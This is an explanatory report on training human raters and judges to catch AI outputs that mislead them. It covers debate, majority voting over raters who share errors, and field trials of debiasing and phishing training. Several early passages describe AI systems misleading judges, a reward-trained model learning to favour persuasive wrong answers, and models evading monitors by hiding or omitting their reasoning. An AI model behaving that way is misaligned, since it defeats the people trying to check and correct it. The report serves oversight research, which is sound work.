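Christiano suggests testing how simple the pieces must be. Ten people each writing a request every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about two million a year. A deliberate search might find harmful requests ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. He would feel fairly safe assuming that a set of 10^8 requests contains no attack, but not a set of 10^30. For comparison, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^8 two-word phrases and 10^28 seven-word phrases.

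Splitting a task so that each person sees only a small part of it makes them less capable as a group. People who each see a few words of a French sentence translate it worse than one person who sees all of it, and if the task is split far enough, the best advice they can give may be to consult a dictionary. Irving and colleagues suggest a milder restriction for debate. They think it unlikely that one short sentence could take control of somebody's mind, so they would keep statements short and let the other AI expose any manipulation that takes several sentences.

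Checkers sometimes do better when they see less. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports a British test in which one AI model looked for violations in another's work. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also read the other model's full reasoning. The cause is unknown, the checker was not a person, and in other tests reading the reasoning helped. Still, an explanation can make a bad action look acceptable, and withholding it from judges removes the need to train them to resist it.

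### Why shared errors survive averaging

All these methods end with human verdicts, and developers can collect many of them. How much that helps depends on the kind of error. Suppose 11 raters compare a right answer with a wrong one. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least six are right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) p^k (1 − p)^(11 − k), summed over k from 6 to 11,

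where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 11. If p is 0.7, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time. Now suppose the wrong answer is so persuasive that p falls to 0.4. The majority is then right only 25 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 raters would be right about 2 per cent of the time. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell draw the same lesson from Condorcet's jury theorem: voting strengthens judgement that is slightly good and worsens judgement that is slightly bad. If raters tend to make their mistakes together, the majority's accuracy moves back towards that of a single rater.

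A reward model averages ratings in a similar way. Random errors narrow the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers, but the right answers stay ahead. Image classifiers can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label remains slightly more common than any wrong one. But when most raters make the same mistake, more ratings make the reward model's preference for the wrong answer more certain.

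Training the chatbot makes shared errors more common. Suppose only one wrong answer in 100 can fool most raters. Such answers hardly matter in a random sample, but they earn more reward than other wrong answers, so the chatbot learns to produce them more often. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that this pressure will concentrate a model's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Something similar happened in the handwriting experiment. With random pixels, the judge's errors were scattered across the digits. When an AI tried to mislead the judge, its successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, as when it passed off a 4 as a 9.

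A judge who rarely errs on ordinary questions may therefore still err often in debates. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. If ε is 1 per cent for the questions people normally receive, trained debaters might steer most debates towards the questions the judge gets wrong. He proposes letting the AI that attacks a claim overrule the judge on up to a fraction ε of questions. The claim then wins only if some argument for it holds up no matter which answers the attacker overrules.

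In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε on questions without an answer key. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could give some idea of it. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the method stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this is not a great option, and a value chosen for usefulness could easily be too low for safety.

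### Choosing, organising and teaching judges

Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify whatever ability the judge brings. Debate would make a biased judge more accurate if she changes her mind when somebody points out the bias, but less accurate if she welcomes flattering evidence. They suspect that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, but they call this an intuition. The threshold could differ from question to question.

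"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposes testing how well people judge through experiments in which both the debaters and the judges are human. The hope is to find, train or assemble "superjudges", by analogy with the unusually accurate amateur forecasters whose skill improved with practice. Researchers could select judges by comparing their verdicts with those of experts or of people who had more time. They could also test practice, debiasing, peer review and argument mapping (diagramming how claims support one another). If people remained poor judges of some kinds of question, developers could train models not to answer them.

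Their own informal trials show that a problem with the debate format can easily be mistaken for a problem with the judge. In a debate about theoretical computer science, lay judges picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question and the honest debater didn't know. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest debater. Two debates are weak evidence, but changing the rules may have done what training the judges would otherwise have attempted.

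AISI's agenda on systematic human error also focuses more on how rating is organised than on teaching raters. Its questions include whether developers should give confident raters more weight, pool ratings, let raters discuss them, allow more time or let raters question the model. Only one of its eight problems is directly about whether people can learn something, namely how long to spend on each choice. Some of these measures could make results worse when a wrong answer is persuasive. If four raters choose the right answer with 60 per cent confidence and seven choose the wrong one with 90 per cent confidence, weighting by confidence increases the wrong answer's lead.

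Judges may also have less evidence in future. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which lets a checker inspect the reasoning as well as the result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such checking possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

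*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in these tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without being told. But a judge trained to look for mistakes in a model's working will find fewer mistakes if the model no longer needs to write its working down.

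### The standard that training must meet

To protect a model's training, a course must remove the errors that reviewers share on the outputs where the model is rewarded for misleading them. Better judgement on other outputs is useful but does not solve this problem. The table shows what two hypothetical courses might do for the 11 raters.

| | Ordinary pairs: each rater right | Ordinary pairs: majority right | Persuasive wrong answers: each rater right | Persuasive wrong answers: majority right |
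|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 70% | 92% | 40% | 25% |
| General course | 80% | 99% | 40% | 25% |
| Targeted course | 70% | 92% | 55% | 63% |

If nine-tenths of the questions in a test were ordinary, the general course would raise a rater's score from 67 to 76 per cent and the targeted course only to 68.5 per cent. An employer would probably buy the general course, but only the targeted course makes the reward model score right answers above persuasive wrong ones. Whether raters choose the right answer over a persuasive wrong one more than 50 per cent of the time matters more here than how much they improve. A course that raised them from 40 to 48 per cent would slow the model's drift towards persuasive errors without reversing it.

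Even the targeted course may not work for long. If reviewers learn to recognise false confidence, a model trained on their new ratings may learn to use misleading statistics, which the reviewers still miss. A realistic trial would therefore teach the reviewers, train a model on their ratings, and then measure how well they judge that model's outputs. For debate, Irving and Askell similarly want the debaters to practise until they are good at winning before anyone measures the judges. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes using AIs to find manipulation techniques first, so that reviewers can learn to detect them.

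Such a trial requires questions with known answers, so developers would have to rely on transfer to questions without them. Irving and Askell think that skill in weighing arguments might carry over between subjects even where expert knowledge does not, but that experiments must establish this before anyone trusts debate.

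## Trials of training people to judge with less bias

Psychologists have tried to train people out of cognitive biases for about half a century, and for most of that time the results were poor. In *Rewiring decision-making* (2024), Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti write that most evidence since 1972, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky formalised the idea of cognitive bias, has supported the view that people cannot learn to decide better.

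In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out four strategies for trainers. Applied to a reviewer of AI outputs, they are:

1. Warn her about a bias, such as automation bias.
2. Tell her which way it pushes, in this case towards approving too much.
3. Give her feedback on her own verdicts.
4. Coach her for longer, with more feedback, practice and techniques for countering the bias.

Early courses often worked on the kind of problem they covered but failed on others. Expertise can be just as narrow. For example, weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015, *Debiasing Decisions*). Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, cite Kahneman's explanation that trained people may correct a bias when something reminds them of it, but get no such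 reminder in ordinary life.

### Games against videos

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single session could do better. They ran two experiments in Pittsburgh, randomly assigning each person to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. 243 people completed the first experiment and 238 completed the second. The videos explained three biases, showed actors committing them and suggested ways to avoid them. The games used all four of Fischhoff's strategies. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and had to make decisions with little evidence. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

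The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias, and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. The second covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information received), judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, and assuming that other people think as we do.

In one practice problem on confirmation bias, a cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients turns out well, and the player has to find out whether the honey was responsible. The informative test is to bake the cake again without the honey and change nothing else, while the biased choice is to keep the honey and change another ingredient.

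Participants took a test before the session, immediately after it and again 8 weeks later (12 weeks in the second experiment). Scores ranged from 0 (no biased answers) to 100. The table shows how far the average score fell from the first test.

| | Straight after | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
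| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

The videos taught people more about biases than the games did. In the first experiment, scores on a test of recognising biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 for viewers and from 36 to 59 for players. Yet the players' own judgements improved more. This supports the premise that knowing about a bias does not remove it, and suggests that practice with feedback helps. But the games also lasted twice as long and taught some logic and statistics, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

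Players of the first game also improved on three kinds of confirmation-bias problem that the game had not taught. Eight weeks later, that improvement had lasted at least as well as their improvement on the kinds it had taught. This is a modest form of transfer, since all the problems were still questions on a test of bias.

Everyone in these experiments received some training, so the experiments did not measure how much people would have improved just by taking a similar test again. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later trial in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. They were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching, although the training games had a larger effect. Some of the reduction in the table may therefore come from taking the tests.

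### A test that nobody announced

To answer Kahneman's objection, researchers have to measure people's judgement when nothing reminds them of the training. Sellier and colleagues did this with 290 graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered students a session with the missing-neighbour game, which it described as a way to improve managerial decisions. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary courses. Different staff ran the two activities, and nobody told the students that the activities were connected.

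In the case, each student leads a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. The prize money makes racing attractive if the engine is unlikely to fail. The engine will almost certainly fail at that day's low temperature, but students can see this only by comparing two graphs drawn to different scales, one of races with engine failures and one of races without. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

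Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of the 108 who had not. The gap is about 13 percentage points, though with groups of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 24 points. The game seems to have changed the decision of one student in seven or eight, and most of the trained students still chose wrongly. The journal's abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* says the trained students were 19 per cent less likely to race than the untrained group, which matches these shares, but some copies of the article print 29 per cent.

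Students picked their own sessions instead of being assigned at random, and more careful students may have signed up for earlier dates. The trained group scored higher on a short test of whether people question their first answer, though the game itself might have caused that. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades, and the effect remained. They also compared only the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case, since these students should have been more alike. In that group, 48 per cent of the trained students chose to race, against 73 per cent of the untrained.

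It is harder to tell whether the trained students judged the evidence better or only became more cautious. Withdrawing was the right answer, so a student who had grown wary of every risky choice would also have done well. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students, but not reliably more against it, and they paid no more attention to the temperature, the decisive clue. Sellier and colleagues found that the trained students' lower confidence did not explain their choices. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have tested this more directly.

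### Training people who already have expertise

Many reviewers are experienced professionals, who may have less to learn from a short course or be less willing to learn. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained 71 people who assess threats such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents for a European government. The 56 valid responses still covered more than half of the country's national risk analysts. The researchers gave the same 40-minute session to 118 master's students. It consisted of a scripted talk on biases and a group exercise based on the racing case, with tests of bias before and after.

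Both groups gave fewer biased answers after the session and improved by about the same amount. The researchers had expected the students to improve more on questions about risk, because they thought the analysts would start out less biased on them. The analysts did start out less biased on those questions, but unexpectedly they were also less biased on general ones. Even after training, the analysts gave the biased answer to more than a third of the confirmation-bias questions, and the students to more than 45 per cent.

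This trial is weaker evidence for training than its title suggests. It had no untrained group, so practice at the test could explain part of the improvement, and a single test straight after a session cannot show whether the improvement lasts. The difference between analysts and students doesn't depend on the training. It suggests that experience, or whatever leads people to become risk analysts, is associated with less confirmation bias. People's belief in their own objectivity did not correlate with how biased their answers were.

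Results in medicine are mixed too. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them. They then made fewer mistakes diagnosing written cases of childhood bipolar disorder. In another study, medical students learned to stop at error-prone moments and reason deliberately, but made no fewer errors on computer-based cases.

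### What the trials show together

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants, all in educational settings. In the 41 trials with usable data on how often people committed biases, training reduced bias by an average of g = 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

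The statistic g is the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. It is not comparable with d′. Suppose untrained people average 50 points on a test of good judgement, and about two-thirds of them score between 30 and 70. With g = 0.26, trained people would average about 55, and the average trained person would do better than 60 per cent of untrained people. A randomly chosen trained person would outscore a randomly chosen untrained person 57 per cent of the time. That figure would range from 54 to 61 per cent across the confidence interval.

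This is much less than the large effects that Morewedge and colleagues reported, partly because they compared people with their own earlier scores, so any benefit of repeating the test counted as an effect of training. The pooled figure may still be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means flaws in the research, such as poorly described random assignment. They also found some sign that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

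*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post by members of the research team, reports that games worked better than lectures, and that courses on several biases at once worked better than courses on one. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge".

That seems to contradict the trials with the missing-neighbour game. Korteling and colleagues suggest that this may be because the game addresses one part of confirmation bias, the way people test a hypothesis they are given. A player can learn the rule of looking for the result that would prove the hypothesis wrong, but may still tend to notice, believe and remember whatever suits their opinions. For example, a reviewer who reads a chatbot's answer about a diet she believes in hasn't been given a hypothesis to test, so she may never think of applying the rule.

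### How long the lessons last and how far they carry

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or that tested whether the training carried over to real behaviour outside it. Only 12 were good enough. All 12 examined whether the effects lasted, and 11 of them tested games or videos that dealt with nearly the same few biases. Most found that the games still had an effect after 8 to 12 weeks, though some effects faded sooner. In one trial, people who had only a slideshow or only a game lost much of their improvement within four weeks, but people who had both kept theirs.

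Only the racing case met the standard for transfer. Korteling and colleagues were unimpressed by it, partly because they took the 19 per cent to be the share of students who showed transfer. That figure is the relative fall in bad decisions. The share of students whose decision changed was nearer 13 per cent, which makes the effect look even smaller. The evidence that the transfer lasted is also weak. Among the 57 students who had played the game more than six weeks before the case, 63 per cent chose to race, compared with 72 per cent of untrained students, and in a group that small the difference could be due to chance.

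People may fail to transfer a lesson because they do not recognise a new problem as an example of the old one. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, tried to teach this recognition by asking people to find the analogy between situations in which the same bias occurs. Their trial had 154 participants and covered ten biases. According to Korteling and colleagues, no single bias was reduced four weeks later, and the only improvement was in a combined score for four statistical errors, such as trusting small samples too much.

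Two newer studies had more encouraging results, and both checked whether training had only made people more suspicious. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) studied 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools, assigning whole classes at random. In a 90-minute lesson, instructors told pupils that a metal ring improved their physical and mental performance, and persuaded 90 per cent of them that it worked at least a little. The instructors then revealed the trick and explained how a fair comparison would have exposed it.

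The pupils then played doctors who tested two imaginary drugs, deciding for each of 40 patients whether to give the drug. One drug was useless, because patients recovered 75 per cent of the time with or without it. A pupil who gave it to 32 patients would see about 24 recover and might credit the drug, without noticing that about 6 of the other 8 recovered too. The second drug worked, raising the recovery rate from 12.5 to 75 per cent. Trained pupils rated the useless drug 0.48 standard deviations less effective than untrained pupils did, but the two groups rated the working drug similarly, so the trained pupils were better at telling the drugs apart. They also gave the useless drug to fewer patients, 53 per cent instead of 66 per cent, which left more untreated patients for comparison.

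Six months later the researchers tested some of the same pupils with a story about injections that made aliens harmless. The benefit had shrunk to 0.27 standard deviations, but the pupils still recognised the injection that worked. The new story had nothing to do with medicine, so the lesson carried over to a new subject. But the task had the same structure, and pupils may have remembered it from the first test.

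In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) studied a much longer course, a semester-long university class. The teacher introduced each rule of reasoning with an easy case. For example, hardly any student would conclude that chocolate causes acne just because somebody ate a bar one day and had a spot the next. Once students had committed to the rule that correlation alone does not prove cause, the teacher spent the rest of the semester giving them harder cases, on subjects from exercise to capital punishment, and reminding them of the rule when they broke it.

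At the end, 113 students from this class and 284 from other philosophy classes rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (very strong reason). One item tested whether students would let money already spent justify spending more, where the right answer was 1. The trained students' average rating fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the others stayed at about 5.5. The trained students also improved greatly on three of the other four rules. Their ratings of two sound arguments fell by only about 0.2 points.

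Sixteen months later, the trained students still did better on new questions testing the same four rules, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. This is the longest-lasting effect in any of these studies, but only 94 students took the later test, and just 28 of them had taken the class. Students had also chosen their own classes, one of the researchers taught the course, and the new questions had the same format as the old ones. By then the trained students were also somewhat more sceptical than the others of one of the two sound arguments. If the result holds up, it suggests that months of varied practice can achieve what an hour of training cannot, though few employers would pay to train every reviewer this way.

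### Learning to spot lies

Research on lie detection tests people's judgement against others who are trying to deceive them. Untrained people do this badly. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combines results from 24,483 judges, who were right 54 per cent of the time on average. They recognised 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths. If a lie counts as a wrong output and calling it a lie counts as a hit, the hit rate is 0.47 and the false alarm rate is 0.39. That gives a d′ of about 0.2, compared with 1.28 for the reviewer in the earlier example before any course.

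*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training improved overall accuracy by g = 0.33, slightly more than the pooled effect of debiasing courses. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy improved by 0.42 on lies and by only 0.06 on truths. Trained people caught more lies without misjudging more truths, so they had become better at telling the two apart.

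Lie-detection lessons on what a speaker says worked better than lessons on body language or tone of voice. Feedback alone had only a small effect, so practice with feedback may not always work. It can help only if lies differ reliably from truths in ways people can find.

The result about content may not carry over to AI outputs, even though reviewers mostly judge text. A chatbot that invents a court case is not necessarily hiding anything, so its answer may contain none of the signs that liars leave. Knowing the signs may not be enough even with human liars. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, people who knew more of the valid signs were slightly better at recognising truths, but no better at recognising lies. The researchers see more promise in asking questions that draw out details and in checking statements against independent evidence, both of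 which a reviewer can do with an AI's answer.

### Teaching forecasters or choosing them

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which people estimated the probability of future political and economic events. Forecasters who took a course of less than an hour on probability and common biases were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than a control group.

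That percentage refers to the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Reducing a score of 0.20 by a tenth gives 0.18, which is about the same as forecasting 58 per cent instead of 55 for something that then happens. The gain is small, but the training took less than an hour per person and the forecasters achieved the gain on real events.

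Training was only one reason the winning team was accurate. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute its success to training, teamwork, better methods of averaging forecasts, and moving the most accurate people into elite teams of "super forecasters". In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues also list finding talented people as a separate cause of the team's success.

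Mellers (2014) found that training, teamwork and placement in elite teams all improved forecasters' calibration and resolution. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, 70 per cent of them happen. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't, so it is close to a reviewer's discrimination. Selection cannot explain all of the elite teams' benefit, because their members also had better colleagues to learn from.

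*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists what predicted forecasters' accuracy. An employer could select people for some of these predictors, such as reasoning ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and could provide others, namely training and teams. The best forecasters also spent longer on each question, revised their forecasts more often and saw forecasting as a skill that needs practice.

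An employer could choose reviewers in the same way, by scoring them on outputs with known answers. Because high scores can be due to luck, the employer would need to retest the best reviewers on new outputs before relying on them. Suppose 100 reviewers are all equally good and judge 70 per cent of outputs correctly in the long run. If each judges 50 outputs, the top ten will average about 81 per cent by chance, but only about 70 per cent on the next 50. Somebody would have to prepare the answers for each retest, whereas forecasters are retested whenever the outcome of another question is known.

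### Fixed puzzles and opponents who adapt

Most of these trials use puzzles that do not change in response to what people have learned, such as those about the useless drug and the racing engine. Forecasters face a changing world, but world events do not depend on which mistakes the forecasters still make after training. Lie-detection studies come closer to testing resistance to manipulation because their speakers try to deceive, but a speaker who does not know what the judges have learned cannot adapt her story to it.

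Such trials are therefore a fair guide to how reviewers will handle unintentional errors. But they can make a course look more effective than it is when an opponent, or a model in training, adapts to what reviewers have learned.

Suppose wrong answers come in four equally common kinds, and untrained reviewers approve 40 per cent of each. A narrow course cuts approval of one kind to 10 per cent and has no effect on the other three. A broad course cuts approval of all four to 32.5 per cent. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, graduates of either course would approve 32.5 per cent of the wrong answers, so a trial would rate the courses as equally good. If an attacker stopped using the kind that the narrow course covers, graduates of that course would approve 40 per cent, the same as untrained reviewers. Graduates of the broad course would still approve 32.5 per cent, unless the attacker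 found a fifth kind that neither course had prepared them for.

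## Field trials of phishing training

Phishing means sending messages that seem to come from a trusted source, such as a bank or the recipient's IT department, to get the recipient to click a harmful link or enter a password. Unlike the puzzles in most debiasing trials, real phishing emails come from people who are trying to deceive the reader and can change their methods.

Phishing is the best-studied case of training ordinary workers to resist manipulation, mainly because it is easy to test. An employer can send its staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and record who clicks. The researchers know which emails are fake, and the staff are busy with their normal work and don't know when a test will arrive. Many employers already run these simulations, so researchers only have to assign the training at random. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026)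 calls the phishing simulation the "canonical" field experiment in company security. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, by Sommestad and Karlzén, combined 48 papers and found that people fell for 21 per cent of the emails on average.

Early results were encouraging. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists many small trials in which training helped, including one from 2008 in which 311 people did better a week after a lesson. It also lists a few failures, such as a short video that made no difference to 101 viewers. Researchers at Leiden University later pooled 69 studies of cybersecurity training, not just phishing training, and found an average improvement of 0.75 standard deviations, nearly three times the pooled effect of debiasing courses. But according to *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, from Leiden Security and Global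 Affairs, 48 of the studies measured outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes and intentions, while 33 measured behaviour, some of them by asking people what they did. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the researchers as saying that changes in behaviour "can only be observed minimally".

### A hospital trial with an untrained group

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial at UC San Diego Health. The 19,789 employees in the trial each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, and ten different emails were used. The employees were randomly assigned to five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link was taken to a lesson (embedded training). The lesson was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email that had fooled the person.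 In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Their odds of clicking were about 9.5 per cent lower, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the email's content mattered far more than the training, as these click rates for six of the ten emails show.

| Subject of the email | Untrained group | Four trained groups |
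|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all groups, 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on the password email and 30.8 per cent on the vacation policy email. Switching from the first to the second would raise an attacker's click rate by 29 percentage points, about 17 times the reduction from training. Training helped most, in relative terms, against the login email, which fooled few people anyway, and made no clear difference to clicks on the vacation email, which fooled the most.

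In the first month 9.7 per cent of employees clicked on a phishing email, and by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click, at the trial's average rate of about 13 per cent, two-thirds would have done so by then. The lower figure suggests that some people are more prone to clicking than others, but the prone group is too large for an employer to deal only with its members. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

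All employees also had to take a general security course every year, with videos and quizzes that dealt heavily with phishing. Earlier research had found that people forget such lessons within months, so employees who had just taken the course should have clicked on phishing links less often than those who took it nearly a year before. Ho and colleagues found no such pattern. Because nobody was exempt from the course, this comparison cannot rule out a small lasting benefit shared by all employees.

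### Lessons that few people read

One reason for the small effect is that most people ignored the lessons. More than half of the embedded sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of them. People were about as likely to complete a repeat lesson as their first one, so fatigue alone does not explain the low completion rate. In the laboratory studies that made embedded training popular, volunteers often spent several minutes on the material.

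Among employees assigned the interactive exercise, those who had completed it at least once had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had not. The exercise may have taught them something, or conscientious people may both finish lessons and click less. Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed the static page did no better than those who didn't, which counts against conscientiousness as the whole explanation. But completing the static page only required pressing a button, whereas completing the exercise required answering every question. Finishing the exercise is therefore a stronger sign of conscientiousness, which could still explain the difference.

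Completed lessons probably explain little of the overall benefit. Suppose that half of all clicks came from people who had clicked before, and that a fifth of those people had completed the exercise. Even if the exercise itself reduced their clicking by 19 per cent, total clicks would fall by only about 2 per cent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.19). Most of the 9.5 per cent must then have come from something that also reached people who closed the page, most likely the news that they had just failed a test.

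*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested mandatory training at an American financial technology firm, which verified that employees completed it. They took either video lectures with a quiz or the same lectures followed by interactive exercises. Within the next three months, each of 12,511 employees received one simulated phishing email. Of the trained employees, 10.5 per cent clicked, compared with 9.8 per cent of the untrained ones. The exercises made no significant difference, and neither course led people to report more of the emails.

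The firm could leave only 462 people in the untrained group, because most employees needed the course for legal reasons. With a group that small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 2 points to an increase of 3.5, a range that includes the result from the hospital trial. Training may also have helped people against the hardest emails while making them slightly worse on easy ones, but only about 170 untrained people received a hard email. The trial rules out a large average benefit from a completed course, but not a small one.

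Reminding employees about phishing may work as well as teaching them about it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who entered a password on the fake website saw a lesson. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training. Among employees who failed at least one test, the table gives the share who failed exactly two or all three.

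| After the first failure | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Lesson and warning email | 13.3% | 0.7% |

Both the lesson and the warning email reduced repeat failures, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Adding the lesson to the email achieved little more than the email alone. The email contained no advice on spotting phishing, so Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a reminder. But the email was also a threat, and nobody received a neutral reminder for comparison, so some of its effect may have come from fear of the manager. People who had to complete the training after failing twice did no better than similar people who had received nothing, although the comparison included only about 20 trainees.

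Interviews support the idea that inattention was the problem. Of the 25 employees interviewed, 20 had failed at least two tests. Almost all remembered the lesson page, but most had not read it, either because they were short of time or because they already realized they had failed a test. The few who had read it said they already knew the rules but had not thought of phishing while working through a pile of emails.

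An earlier and larger trial had suggested that lessons do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021, *Phishing in Organizations*) sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees were shown a voluntary lesson page when they failed. That half clicked 3,593 times, on about 6.1 per cent of the emails, while the other half clicked 3,087 times, on about 5.2 per cent. One possible reason is that the page gave employees a false sense of security. Among survey respondents who remembered it, 43 per cent said that it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent said that the company was protecting them from bad emails, but only 151 people completed the survey. The emails also arrived about two months apart on average, so the page's effect as a reminder may have faded between them.

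The hospital trial and this one disagree about the direction of the effect, but in both it was less than two percentage points.

### Why a useless lesson can look good or bad

Many companies judge embedded training by following the employees who clicked, which can make the training look better or worse than it is. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are careless and click on half of all phishing emails, while the other 900 are careful and click on 5 per cent. Everyone who clicks gets a lesson that has no effect. On the first email, 50 careless and 45 careful employees click. On the second, about 27 of those 95 click again, or 29 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent of the employees who did not click the first time.

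A manager who compares the two groups could conclude that the lesson quadruples clicking, or could conclude that it works very well because 71 per cent of the people who failed the first test passed the second.

The best-known recent reported success relies partly on the second kind of reasoning. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 related European companies for a year. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short lesson before returning to work. The researchers report that people who received this feedback were 70 per cent less likely to fail again, but the figure is the share of people who failed once and did not fail again.

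The study's other main result is that the share of emails that fooled people fell from 8.5 per cent in January to about 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. There was no untrained group, though, and the emails changed during the year. The share of people fooled ranged from zero to 36 per cent depending on the email, so a change in the mix of emails could have produced the same fall. New staff made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. They had had less training, but they were also less familiar with their new employer's normal emails.

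Companies that sell training make similar comparisons. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* reports that, according to the vendor KnowBe4, about a third of employees are likely to fall for phishing before training and 19 per cent after three months of it. Proofpoint, whose platform the hospital used for its trial, acknowledges that large evaluations with control groups have found "almost zero efficacy".

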